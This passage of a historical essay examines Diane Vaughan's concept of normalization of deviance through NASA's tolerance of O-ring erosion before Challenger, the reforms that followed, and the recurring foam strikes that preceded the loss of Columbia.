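# Columbia's foam strikes and whether naming the normalization of deviance prevents it

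## Normalization of deviance, the space shuttle and the question about awareness

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which a group comes to accept as normal something its own standards first counted as a fault. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 book about the NASA decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Writers on aviation, computer security and corporate wrongdoing have since borrowed the term, sometimes using it more loosely than Vaughan did.

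Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals in a booster rocket joint, and NASA knew that such seals had been damaged on earlier flights. The agency redesigned the joint, moved managers and set up a new safety office at headquarters. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, sixteen minutes before its scheduled landing, killing another seven astronauts. NASA had known for about two decades that insulating foam came off the fuel tank, and during Columbia's launch a piece of it had broken open the front edge of the left wing.

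Vaughan's book on the Challenger accident had been in print for seven years when Columbia was lost, 17 years after Challenger. The book closed with a warning, which Vaughan (2004) quotes in *Theorizing disaster*, a later essay on how she did the research. NASA was again short of money, few of the top officials who had lived through Challenger were still there, and "History repeats, as economy and production are again priorities." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) records that Sally Ride, a former astronaut who served on both investigations, noticed "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan described a NASA luncheon she later attended, where a woman broke into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

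People who teach the term presumably hope that those who know it will notice when they are accepting deviations as normal, and stop in time. The two accidents cast some doubt on that hope but do not settle the question, because it is unclear who at NASA knew what, or what they could have done about it.

### The shuttle and its weak points

At launch the shuttle consisted of an orbiter, an external fuel tank and two solid rocket boosters. The orbiter, a winged craft about the size of a small airliner, carried the crew into space and back to a runway. It rode on the external tank, which was 154 feet long and fed liquid oxygen and liquid hydrogen to the orbiter's three main engines. The boosters supplied 85 percent of the thrust, burned for about two minutes and then parachuted into the ocean for reuse.

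Both accidents began with parts that looked minor. Technicians assembled each booster from segments, and rubber-like rings called O-rings sealed the joints against the burning gas inside. Each joint had a primary O-ring and a secondary one that engineers regarded as a backup. The design gave engineers no reason to expect that gas would erode either ring.

Without insulation, the propellants in the tank would boil, and ice would form on the outside, break off at launch and damage the orbiter. Workers used machines to spray an inch or two of foam over large areas and shaped thicker pieces by hand around particular fittings. The foam that hit Columbia came from one of these hand-shaped pieces, the left bipod ramp, which covered part of the attachment between the tank and the orbiter near the orbiter's nose.

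The orbiter's thin aluminum structure had to survive the heat of re-entry. Tiles that were 90 percent air and 10 percent silica protected most of the areas exposed to medium and high heat. The nose cap and the leading edges of the wings, where the air reached 2,800 to 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit, had panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, made from layers of graphite cloth. Parts of this protection were so delicate that a lightly pressed thumbnail left a mark, so NASA's specifications barred the tank from shedding debris, apart from the normal wearing away of insulation under heating. They required the tiles and panels to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a penny dropped one foot, so a chunk of foam hitting the orbiter was a fault by NASA's own standard.

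### How NASA classed faults

Every shuttle mission produced anomalies, meaning hardware behavior that departed from what the design required or predicted. When managers formally logged one as an "In-Flight Anomaly", a specific part of NASA had to resolve it before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. NASA had a fixed set of terms for the outcome, and the Columbia board reproduced many of them.

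| Term | Meaning at NASA |
|---|---|
| In-family | A problem that NASA has met before, analyzed and understood. Performance outside the permitted limits can also count, if NASA has met it before and the program approves the label. |
| Out-of-family | Performance outside the expected range, or of a kind that NASA has not met before. |
| Accepted risk | A threat that NASA understands, cannot completely eliminate and considers unlikely to recur. |
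| No safety-of-flight issue | A threat that NASA understands and judges harmless to the crew and vehicle. |
| Waiver | Formal permission to fly although the vehicle does not meet a requirement. |

NASA used the term "safety-of-flight issue" for a problem it judged could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. It treated lesser damage as a maintenance issue to repair after landing.

The definitions of "in-family", "accepted risk" and "no safety-of-flight issue" all include the word "understood". That is a demanding condition, and NASA often seems not to have met it. The Columbia board concluded that engineers understood what was happening with both the O-rings and the foam, but never why. NASA introduced the in-family label after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, which meant that familiar ones got less. This was another weakness, because a fault can become familiar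 merely by happening several times without a disaster.

NASA routinely granted waivers. At the time of the Columbia accident, its critical items list had 4,222 entries for components whose failure would mean the loss of the orbiter and crew. The Columbia board found that 3,233 of them had waivers, and that more than 36 percent of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

The decision to launch went through the Flight Readiness Review, which had four tiers of meetings. Project engineers presented their analyses at the lowest tier. At the top meeting, usually held about two weeks before launch, senior managers and contractors signed a certificate that the vehicle was ready and that they accepted the remaining risk. From two days before launch until landing, the Mission Management Team handled problems beyond the authority of the launch and flight directors. This team was a group of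 managers whose head reported to the manager of the shuttle program.

### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan began by collecting cases of misconduct by organizations, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) appeared to have found one. Its 1986 report described managers under heavy schedule pressure who had broken rules and overridden worried engineers. Vaughan studied the three most controversial apparent violations and found, in the thirteenth month of the project, that NASA's own rules had permitted all three. She dropped the misconduct hypothesis and began to reconstruct the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 in order, using NASA's documents and about 9,000 pages of interviews by government investigators. Her resulting explanation has three layers.

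The lowest layer is the series of decisions. Engineers inspecting a booster after a flight found damage to an O-ring and treated it as a possible danger. They analyzed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate that much damage, and set a numerical limit. The next flight came back safely, and the limit became a precedent. When they later found somewhat worse damage, they judged it against the precedent instead of the original design, which had allowed none. The Columbia board later compared this body of accepted experience to an elastic waistband.

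The information reaching the engineers made the drift hard to notice. In *System Effects*, a chapter that applies the theory to both accidents, Vaughan distinguishes mixed, weak and routine signals. Signals were mixed when clean flights followed a damaged one, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. They were weak when the damage had an unusual cause that nobody expected to recur. They became routine once damage was frequent, and people read the damage as evidence that the machine was behaving as predicted. Vaughan calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

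To explain why nobody stopped to fix the joint properly, Vaughan turns to what she calls the culture of production, the shared assumptions that make keeping to schedule and budget look like proper engineering practice. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget at the start of the shuttle program and made efficiency the measure of success. Engineers adapted to this easily because their training had taught them to expect compromises between cost, schedule and safety. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan of spending far more time on parachutes than on joints, because an expensive booster sank if a parachute failed, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings".

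NASA stopped flying to correct plainly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct to a main engine, even though this delayed the schedule. According to Vaughan, schedule pressure affected how NASA handled ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, for which nobody could justify the time and money of a thorough analysis.

The remaining layer is what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which an organization's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from the people overseeing the work, without anyone concealing it. Everyone at NASA knew that O-rings came back damaged. But while the lowest tier of the Flight Readiness Review involved thick packages of charts and day-long arguments, the top tier got two pages and ten minutes, with the doubts and contradictory data left out. NASA's internal safety staff depended for money and authority on the agency they were checking, and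 outside inspectors came only at intervals. The Rogers Commission noticed the same weakness in oversight. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, argued by teleconference against flying in the cold, and no one had thought to invite a safety representative.

### What the concept denies

Vaughan argues that the loss of Challenger was a mistake, and that managers neither knowingly gambled with the crew's lives nor broke NASA's rules. In her term, "deviance" refers to the hardware departing from its design, which people approved step by step through the proper channels.

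The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, gave the best-known statement of the opposite view when he compared the launches to Russian roulette. He was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on engineering charts for the boosters. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle and traced them to a 1981 NASA safety document. According to the document, some risk would always remain and engineers had to judge whether it was acceptable, so the phrase showed that they had followed the procedure. Commission members had similarly misunderstood waivers. When they heard that a manager had "waived" a launch restriction, they thought the manager had ignored it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that followed an extra review.

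The Columbia board agreed with Vaughan on this point, writing that the comparison with Russian roulette was possible only in hindsight. This is weaker support than it looks because Vaughan worked on the board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), largely wrote the chapter in question.

Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and only Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had argued hardest against the launch, rejected her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. The others' agreement may not count for much, since several of them stood to gain from an account that cleared them of wrongdoing. Vaughan's documentary evidence that managers followed procedure seems solid. The managers' private beliefs are harder to establish, and part of the evidence is what they said after seven people had died. The Columbia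 board insisted that individuals remained responsible for their actions whatever the system around them.

Popular use of the term often omits the point about rules. Schneier (2016), in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, quotes a pilot's article on a business jet that crashed on takeoff in 2014 after its crew had repeatedly ignored procedures and checklists. The definition in that article describes people so used to deviant behavior that they no longer notice it, although "they far exceed their own rules". Stricter enforcement might well have helped that crew, but it would have done little at NASA, which came to accept the damage by following its rules.

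### Four kinds of awareness

An organization can be aware of such a pattern in several ways, and one doesn't guarantee the others. It may remember a past accident. Everyone at NASA in 2003 knew about Challenger, but a person can remember that accident as a story about cold weather and rubber seals. Knowing the general pattern, under Vaughan's name or another, usually takes reading or teaching. Someone also has to recognize that a current anomaly, with its safe flights and signed approvals, fits the pattern. Even that achieves little unless somebody can stop the work because of it. In 1986, one engineer told investigators of wishing to have done everything possible to stop the Challenger launch, then added, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything."

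Four questions apply to every case that follows: Did the people involved remember an earlier accident? Did they know the general pattern? Did they recognize it in the problem before them? Could anyone stop the work for that reason?

Vaughan's theory gives some reason to expect that teaching the pattern would help. Engineers examined O-ring damage and foam strikes one incident at a time, and a name for the trend might have prompted them to consider the incidents together. But the theory also gives a reason for doubt, because if each decision follows the rules and feels like ordinary good practice, people who know the term may not recognize that it applies. Vaughan argued in 1996 that replacing managers would not prevent another accident, because their successors would face the same forces.

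Recognition is also the hardest of the four to establish afterwards, because a disaster makes earlier doubts seem stronger than they were at the time. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference before the Challenger launch. The Rogers Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching to testify, so the public heard nothing from those who had thought it safe to fly.

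## O-ring erosion before Challenger and the reforms that followed

Engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in charge of the boosters, objected to the joint design years before the shuttle flew. In 1977 the contractor, Morton Thiokol, tested the strength of a booster case by filling it with high-pressure water. The metal parts of the joint bent apart by up to 0.052 inches, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that they would close. This "joint rotation" reduced the compression of the O-rings just after ignition, when they had to seal. Thiokol did not expect serious trouble from it. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and drafted two memos of protest. His branch chief signed them in 1978 and 1979, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

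In 1982, after more tests, Marshall's managers accepted part of Ray's argument, that the secondary O-ring might not work as a backup once the joint had rotated. That December they reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA required a backup for such parts, so the shuttle needed a waiver, which a headquarters official signed on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. In practice, people still relied on the secondary O-ring. Glynn Lunney, a former manager of the shuttle program, told the Commission he had assumed that it would work unless several parts happened to be at the limits of their permitted sizes.

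### Damage flight by flight

The O-rings were a little over a quarter of an inch thick. Hot gas could damage them by cutting into a sealed ring in a narrow jet, or by slipping past a ring before it sealed, leaving soot behind it. Engineers called the second kind of damage "blow-by" and worried about it more, because a ring loses material much faster while gas is flowing around it. Damage appeared in the joints that attached the nozzles and in the field joints, which workers closed at the launch site and which were the type that failed on Challenger.

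The table shows O-ring damage on shuttle flights up to Challenger's last launch, the 25th flight. It draws on the Rogers Commission's review of the briefing papers for each Flight Readiness Review. The fourth flight is not listed because its boosters sank and their O-rings could not be inspected. The other flights not listed had no O-ring damage.

| Flight | Launch | Damage (erosion depth in inches) | What later reviews heard |
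|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nov 1981 | 0.053, field joint | Nothing |
| 6 | Apr 1983 | Heat marks in both nozzle joints | Nothing |
| 10 | Feb 1984 | 0.040, field joint; 0.039, nozzle | First use of "acceptable" erosion |
| 11 | Apr 1984 | 0.034, nozzle | A briefing at the lowest tier, nothing at the top |
| 12 | Aug 1984 | 0.028, field joint; 0.046, nozzle; first blow-by | First use of "allowable" erosion |
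| 13, 14 | Oct, Nov 1984 | None | No damage |
| 15 | Jan 1985 | 0.038, field joint; blow-by in four joints; first heat damage to a secondary ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| 16 | Apr 1985 | 0.068, nozzle | Nothing |
| 17 | Apr 1985 | 0.171, nozzle; 0.032 on the secondary ring | Problem "closed" |
| 18 | June 1985 | 0.023, nozzle; blow-by | Nothing |
| 19 | July 1985 | Heat marks in one nozzle joint | No damage |
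| 20 | Aug 1985 | 0.064, nozzle | "Within experience base" |
| 21 | Oct 1985 | None | Normal performance |
| 22 | Oct 1985 | 0.075, nozzle; blow-by in two field joints | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 23 | Nov 1985 | 0.039, nozzle; blow-by | "No 61-B flight anomalies" at the top tier |
| 24 | Jan 1986 | 0.004, field joint; 0.011, nozzle; blow-by | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

The erosion on the second flight was the deepest in any field joint before Challenger. Thiokol blamed holes in the putty lining the joint, which let through a thin jet of gas, and experimented with ways of laying the putty. No ring eroded again in flight until 1984, which made the erosion a mixed signal in Vaughan's sense and gave engineers some reason to think they had dealt with the cause.

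After erosion returned in two joints on the tenth flight, Thiokol calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with a cut of 0.095 inches still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. In March 1984 reviewers accepted this as a reason to fly. The design had allowed no erosion, but NASA now had a limit of 0.090 inches, about 5 percent less than the deepest cut in that test. George Morefield, an engineer at another contractor, wrote to Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, that the shuttle joint seemed more likely to fail than the similar one on the Titan rocket, and suggested a panel to study the putty. NASA headquarters also ordered a formal review of the joints, but did not require an answer before the next launch. Marshall and Thiokol gave their full answer in August 1985, nine flights later.

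Meanwhile, a NASA safety check was making the erosion more frequent. Technicians tested each assembled joint by blowing air between the two rings. At low pressure the putty could hold the air in and hide a faulty ring, so they raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure made more holes in the putty. Nozzle joints were damaged on 12 percent of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds, 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200. Thiokol and NASA knew about the trade-off and accepted it because a leak test that could miss a faulty ring seemed worse. Since they could explain the damage and expected more of it, it became a routine signal.

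The fifteenth flight, in January 1985, took off with its O-rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest launch until then. Gas blew past the primary rings in four joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Mulloy urgently asked for the whole history of O-ring erosion to be presented at the next review. Thiokol's engineers told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely, but also that Florida had just had its worst temperature change on record. Few people expected such cold again soon, so the cold-weather warning was a weak signal in Vaughan's sense. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". An 18-page briefing had shrunk to a page or two by the time it reached the top tier of review, and it did not mention temperature.

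The damage on the seventeenth flight should have been harder to explain away. The primary ring in a nozzle joint had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice what Thiokol had called the maximum possible, and the secondary ring had eroded too. Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, later suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was at least suspect for the field joint. Mulloy replied that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and that this one never had. He said the leak test at 100 pounds had missed the fault. Technicians would now test every nozzle joint at 200 pounds. NASA therefore treated the damage as a defect in one ring and the higher-pressure test as the remedy. On 2 July 1985 Mulloy presented the problem to the top-tier review as closed, and for the first time gave a reason for tolerating erosion of the secondary ring.

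Mulloy placed a formal "launch constraint" on the shuttle, which required NASA to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. He then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights and for Challenger. NASA's procedures required him to report it to the program manager in Houston, who never heard of it. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the constraint's purpose was to check at each review that the latest damage was "within our experience base", which grew with every flight. Arnold Aldrich, the program manager, found afterwards that Marshall had not been classing the erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it in the system meant to alert him to repeated faults.

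### Who saw the pattern

Several Thiokol engineers warned of the danger before the accident. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly wrote to his vice president that the company had "mistakenly accepted" a policy of flying without fear of failure while it looked for a fix. He wrote that if a field joint behaved as the nozzle joint had, it would be a "jump ball" whether it held, and he warned of the loss of human life. Thiokol formed a task force, but in October one of its members, Robert Ebeling, began a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

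On 19 August Thiokol and Marshall also briefed headquarters staff on every earlier case of erosion. The presenters called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but concluded it was safe to continue flying. The Commission thought this history alone should have led NASA to fix the joint before the next flight.

In December 1985 Marshall's engineering director wanted to clear problems that had been open for more than six months, and Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problems. When the Commission's chairman asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, why he had proposed this before the repair was finished, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry an error.

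A Commission member asked Ebeling whether it had distressed him to watch people accept first heat damage, then a little erosion, then more. He said it had, and that he had thought Thiokol should ship no more motors. Asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Ebeling was speaking after the accident, so hindsight may have influenced his account. Boisjoly's memo is better evidence because he wrote it six months before the accident. Both men saw what was happening without Vaughan's term, which did not yet exist, but neither had the authority to stop a launch.

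### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected about 26 degrees at launch the next morning. That evening Thiokol's engineers, on a teleconference from Utah, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53 degrees.

The engineers' main evidence was the soot from the cold flight a year earlier, which Boisjoly had inspected himself, and a bench test of how fast a compressed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100 degrees the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped. In flight the joint had to seal within a fraction of a second.

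Others on the line pointed out that blow-by had also occurred on the twenty-second flight, at 75 degrees. Mulloy cited two tests at 30 degrees in which a ring had sealed, though not in a real joint. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he could not.

The night before the launch, NASA and Thiokol compared only the flights with O-ring damage, though they also had records of the undamaged ones. The damaged flights showed no obvious trend between 53 and 75 degrees. The Rogers Commission later included the undamaged flights and found that all four launches at 63 degrees or below had heat damage in a field joint, compared with three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above. The engineers were right about the cold, but a simple chart of every flight would have supported their case better than the few striking examples they used.

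George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful flights without it. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation.

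Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could prove that the motor would fail. Mulloy and his superior did not tell Aldrich about the argument because they considered it settled at their level. Challenger launched with the joint at 31 degrees.

### What the Commission blamed and asked for

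The Commission put much of the blame on managers. It said that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's had overruled their engineers "to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The Commission also criticized what it called NASA's "silent safety program", whose staff NASA had cut while flights increased, and a launch schedule that the agency lacked the resources to meet.

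The Commission also wrote that as damage to the rings mounted, NASA and Thiokol increased "the amount of damage considered 'acceptable'". It warned that major problems had dropped out of the reporting system because NASA tracked only anomalies outside its past experience. Anyone at NASA who read the 1986 report could therefore have learned about this pattern ten years before Vaughan named it.

The Commission's recommendations dealt mostly with management, procedures and the safety organization. It told NASA to stop managers from withholding problems, "whether by changes of personnel, organization, indoctrination or all three". It called for rules on launch constraints, records of the main meetings, more astronauts in management and a flight rate that matched the agency's resources. It also wanted a new safety office that was independent of the programs it checked and had direct authority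 over safety work throughout the agency. The head of the office would report directly to NASA's Administrator.

### What NASA changed

NASA's reforms went further than the Commission had asked, according to Vaughan. Managers involved in the launch decision moved to other jobs or retired early. Engineers redid the analysis of how each part could fail, reviewed every entry on the critical items list and fixed what they could. The agency set up databases to record all anomalies and track trends. Engineers had attended only the lower tiers of the Flight Readiness Review, but could now take part in every tier. Astronauts joined the top-tier review and signed the final authorization to launch. Headquarters took control of the program from Houston and opened the new safety office in July 1986.

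The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987) that NASA had met or was meeting the intent of all 39 of the Commission's recommendations. The shuttle flew again on 29 September 1988. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, thought that the safety office had "come a long way" toward independence but that its future would depend largely on management's backing.

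The reforms also appear to have lasted for some years. For GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996), auditors watched launch decisions and questioned managers, safety staff and contractors' engineers. They concluded that people felt free to raise safety concerns and to take them higher if their own managers did not address them. When a problem appeared in a booster joint in 1995, NASA kept the program's senior managers involved and held weekly press meetings, a very different response from its handling of the O-rings. GAO had less praise for the anomaly records. An internal study in January 1995 had found important information missing from thousands of entries in one database, and officials described records in another as often unreliable.

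### What NASA never did

The new safety office never got what the Commission had asked for. According to the Columbia board, its head lacked direct authority over safety work across the agency, and each center's safety office still depended on other programs for money.

GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990) found that the safety offices at NASA's centers had about $124 million that year, over 90 percent of it from the projects they were checking or from the headquarters offices supervising those projects. The safety director at Johnson Space Center said this was the same arrangement as before Challenger. He had warned headquarters that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity." GAO recommended giving the whole budget to the headquarters safety office.

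NASA declined because it feared that project managers would feel less responsible for safety if another office paid for it. It also thought it was healthy for safety staff to defend their budgets against other needs, and said that central control would require many more people. These arguments had some support, since safety managers at Goddard Space Flight Center agreed with the existing system and GAO had found no case in which it had done harm. But the O-rings had also flown for years without causing a disaster, so the absence of harm by 1990 was weak evidence that the arrangement was safe. NASA never changed it, and the NASA Office of Inspector General (2001) recorded that the money for shuttle safety staff at Johnson still came from the orbiter, tank and engine projects.

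### What budget cuts undid

Other reforms took effect but later weakened. NASA received extra money after Challenger, but cuts followed, and Daniel Goldin, who became Administrator in 1992, ran the agency under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". By 1996 NASA had to cut another $2.5 billion from the shuttle budget over five years while meeting a compressed launch schedule for the International Space Station. Some of the managers and safety staff who praised the program to GAO also worried about the cuts and a plan to hand shuttle operations to a single contractor.

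NASA went ahead with the plan that year. The contractor, United Space Alliance, took over much of the direct checking of work, while NASA monitored it mainly through reviews and statistics, which it called "insight". The Columbia board later found that NASA had dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections and lost much of its own safety expertise, and that less experienced engineers had replaced experienced ones who left. Little of this was obvious at the time. In November 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the contract and reported that it had created no unacceptable risks.

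### The warning of 1999

In July 1999 a shuttle had several faults during its climb to orbit. Inspectors then found damaged wiring in every orbiter, and NASA grounded the fleet for repairs. The agency also asked Henry McDonald, director of its Ames Research Center, to lead an outside review, which became the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team. McDonald (2003) recalled in *Statement of Henry McDonald on appearing before the CAIB, March 6, 2003* that Goldin had urged him to "leave no stone unturned" and that the team had produced more than 90 findings.

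NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) begins with the points that NASA had to provide enough money and staff to stop the erosion of processes critical to flight safety, and that the shuttle's past success did not rule out serious problems. As the Columbia board summarized the report, the program was wrongly using past success to justify accepting more risk. The team also found that the safety organization was not independent enough and that cost cuts and a fuller launch schedule were giving workers a mixed message.

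Three years before Columbia, a team that NASA had appointed told the agency that it was repeating the reasoning behind the O-ring decisions. The warning was general, however. NASA's *Associate Administrator for Space Flight*, a statement on the findings by the official who had commissioned the review, noted that the team also fully endorsed further flights once NASA had dealt with the team's immediate concerns. Another team, which NASA formed to plan improvements, recommended removing barriers to communication and encouraging "a culture of trust and openness". In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reported that NASA still had no truly independent safety body with the power to halt critical work. It proposed that no shuttle should launch without such a body's consent.

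### Incomplete lessons or forgotten ones

Many people concluded after Columbia that NASA had forgotten Challenger. According to an article on SpaceRef, a space news site, some at the agency "had simply not absorbed, or had forgotten" the lessons of earlier disasters.

Vaughan disagrees. In her reading, NASA learned the Commission's lessons, but those lessons were incomplete. The Commission traced the accident mainly to individual managers' misjudgments. It blamed NASA's leaders for the crowded schedule and the safety cuts without mentioning the White House and congressional decisions that had left the agency short of money, and it made no recommendation about NASA's culture. The agency therefore replaced managers and rewrote procedures, but the pressures behind the old decisions remained and grew stronger in the 1990s. A long run of safe flights then revived the belief that the shuttle was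 a proven vehicle that needed less checking.

Vaughan's account fits the history better than simple forgetting does. Ten years after Challenger, NASA was still following many of the reforms, and much of the later decline came from budget decisions and a publicly available contract. Vaughan concedes that nobody can tell how much ordinary laxity contributed. She also points out that any accidents the reforms prevented can't be seen, so the reforms may have been more effective than they look.

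But she is too lenient on NASA in at least one respect. The Commission told the agency to make its safety office independent, and GAO repeated the advice in 1990. NASA considered and rejected it, so neither forgetting nor an incomplete lesson explains the failure. The Commission also warned NASA against tracking only unfamiliar anomalies, yet the agency's later "in-family" label had the same effect as that practice.

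The reforms may even have made the pattern harder to recognize. Vaughan reports that NASA had changed so much after Challenger that people there thought of it as a different agency, and that in 2003, before the Columbia board published its findings, many of them saw no parallel between the two accidents. They remembered Challenger as a problem that NASA had already fixed.

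## Foam loss from 1981 to 2002

NASA's rules did not allow the external tank to shed debris, but it did on the shuttle's first flight, in April 1981. Debris hit Columbia so often that technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers said that if they had known about the debris in advance, "they would have had a difficult time clearing Columbia for flight."

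Routine tile repair made it easy to keep flying despite foam strikes. Before the shuttle first flew, NASA expected launch and re-entry to wear out some tiles, and managers set aside time and money to replace them. Foam strikes added to that work, whereas nobody had a maintenance plan for eroded O-rings.

In June 1983, photographs showed for the first time that the left bipod ramp had lost foam. A 19-by-12-inch piece had come off during STS-7. (NASA gave each mission an STS number, not always in launch order.) Managers logged an In-Flight Anomaly but closed it at the next Flight Readiness Review because technicians had repaired the tiles. The review's papers did not mention correcting the cause of the foam loss, which the tile repairs did not address.

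Foam still worried people at the time of the Challenger accident. Arnold Aldrich, the program manager, described it to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well NASA managed risk. Four or five tanks had shed pieces of foam up to a foot long from high on the tank, where they had "a good shot at the Orbiter underbelly". NASA had used a camera to find the source, then discussed with Rockwell, the orbiter's builder, what repairs would be acceptable. By Aldrich's own account, NASA had already moved from preventing the damage to deciding what it could accept.

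### The damage to Atlantis in 1988

Debris came close to destroying Atlantis on STS-27R in December 1988, the second flight after Challenger. Film of the launch showed something large hitting the orbiter about 85 seconds into the flight. The next day Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the tiles with a camera on the robot arm. The commander, Hoot Gibson, later said Atlantis "looked like it had been blasted by a shotgun". In Smithsonian Magazine's *Space Shuttle Astronauts Tell All* (2024), Gibson recalls thinking, "We are going to die." Mission Control told the crew the damage was not a serious concern.

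Gibson also remembers looking at more than 700 shredded tiles, but that number probably comes from the inspection after landing. NASA's *STS-27R OV-104 Orbiter TPS Damage Review Team Summary Report* (1989) records that the crew saw about two dozen damaged areas in orbit. On the ground, inspectors counted 707 damage sites, 298 of them more than an inch across. One tile was missing from over an antenna, where a thick aluminum plate withstood the heat. Gibson told the Columbia board that the heat might otherwise have burned through.

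NASA treated the damage to Atlantis as extraordinary and ran a full investigation. An orbiter usually came back with about eight marks longer than an inch on its right side, and the investigators calculated that the count for this flight was 50 standard deviations above normal. They worked through more than 250 possible causes, tested scraps of material from the tiles and calculated which pieces could have hit the orbiter hard enough to cause the damage.

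They concluded that the debris had most likely come from insulation on the nose of the right booster, although they called the evidence "predominantly circumstantial". Workers had left that insulation unpainted for 45 days, compared with about 15 on earlier flights, and tests showed that a week of humid air could weaken it by 30 to 40 percent. A piece only a quarter of an inch thick, 5 inches wide and 10 inches long could have broken the missing tile.

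The investigators warned about more than the booster. They wrote that large debris "could lead to Criticality 1 conditions", the category NASA had used for the booster joint. They found that people were generally unaware of how easily debris damaged the tiles, and that attention to tile damage varied with its severity. They recommended a permanent team to keep records and analyze trends, more cameras, and design changes to eliminate debris at its source.

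By the next flight NASA had improved insulation for the booster's nose, so managers closed the problem. The repair was sensible, but it dealt only with the source investigators had identified. Fourteen years later the Columbia board found that NASA had still not adequately analyzed the trend in foam losses.

### How much foam came off

The Columbia board asked NASA to search its photographs for every loss of foam from the bipod ramps. The table lists the six losses NASA found from before Columbia's last flight, all from the left ramp.

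| Flight | Launch | Foam missing from the ramp | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the tiles and closed the anomaly |
| STS-32R | January 1990 | The edge of a hole up to 28 inches across in nearby foam | Made vent holes for trapped gas and closed the anomaly |
| STS-50 | June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | Closed the anomaly, with two offices giving different reasons |
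| STS-52 | October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
| STS-62 | March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
| STS-112 | October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Ordered a study and kept flying |

NASA had clear enough pictures of the left ramp for only 72 of the 113 shuttle flights. Seven of those 72 flights (about 10 percent), including Columbia's last, lost foam there. Pictures of the right ramp, available for 66 flights, showed no foam loss. The board thought that a liquid oxygen line might partly shield the right ramp from the airflow. Five of the seven losses were on Columbia. The board decided that this was probably because Columbia had carried suitable cameras for longer than most orbiters, though it had at first suspected that NASA had overlooked an obvious pattern.

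Smaller losses were much more common. Photographs showed foam coming off on 65 of the 79 flights NASA had pictures of, and marks on the tiles suggested it had come off on the rest. Orbiters came back with an average of 143 marks in their tiles, 31 of them over an inch. Ice, fragments of the launch pad and runway debris made some of the marks, but the board thought foam had probably caused most of them.

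### Changing labels in the 1990s

In 1990 NASA began to call foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning one that affected the work of preparing an orbiter for its next flight. NASA kept logging anomalies and trying repairs, but with less urgency. In January 1992 foam damaged Discovery, and for the first time NASA launched the next mission before closing the foam anomaly.

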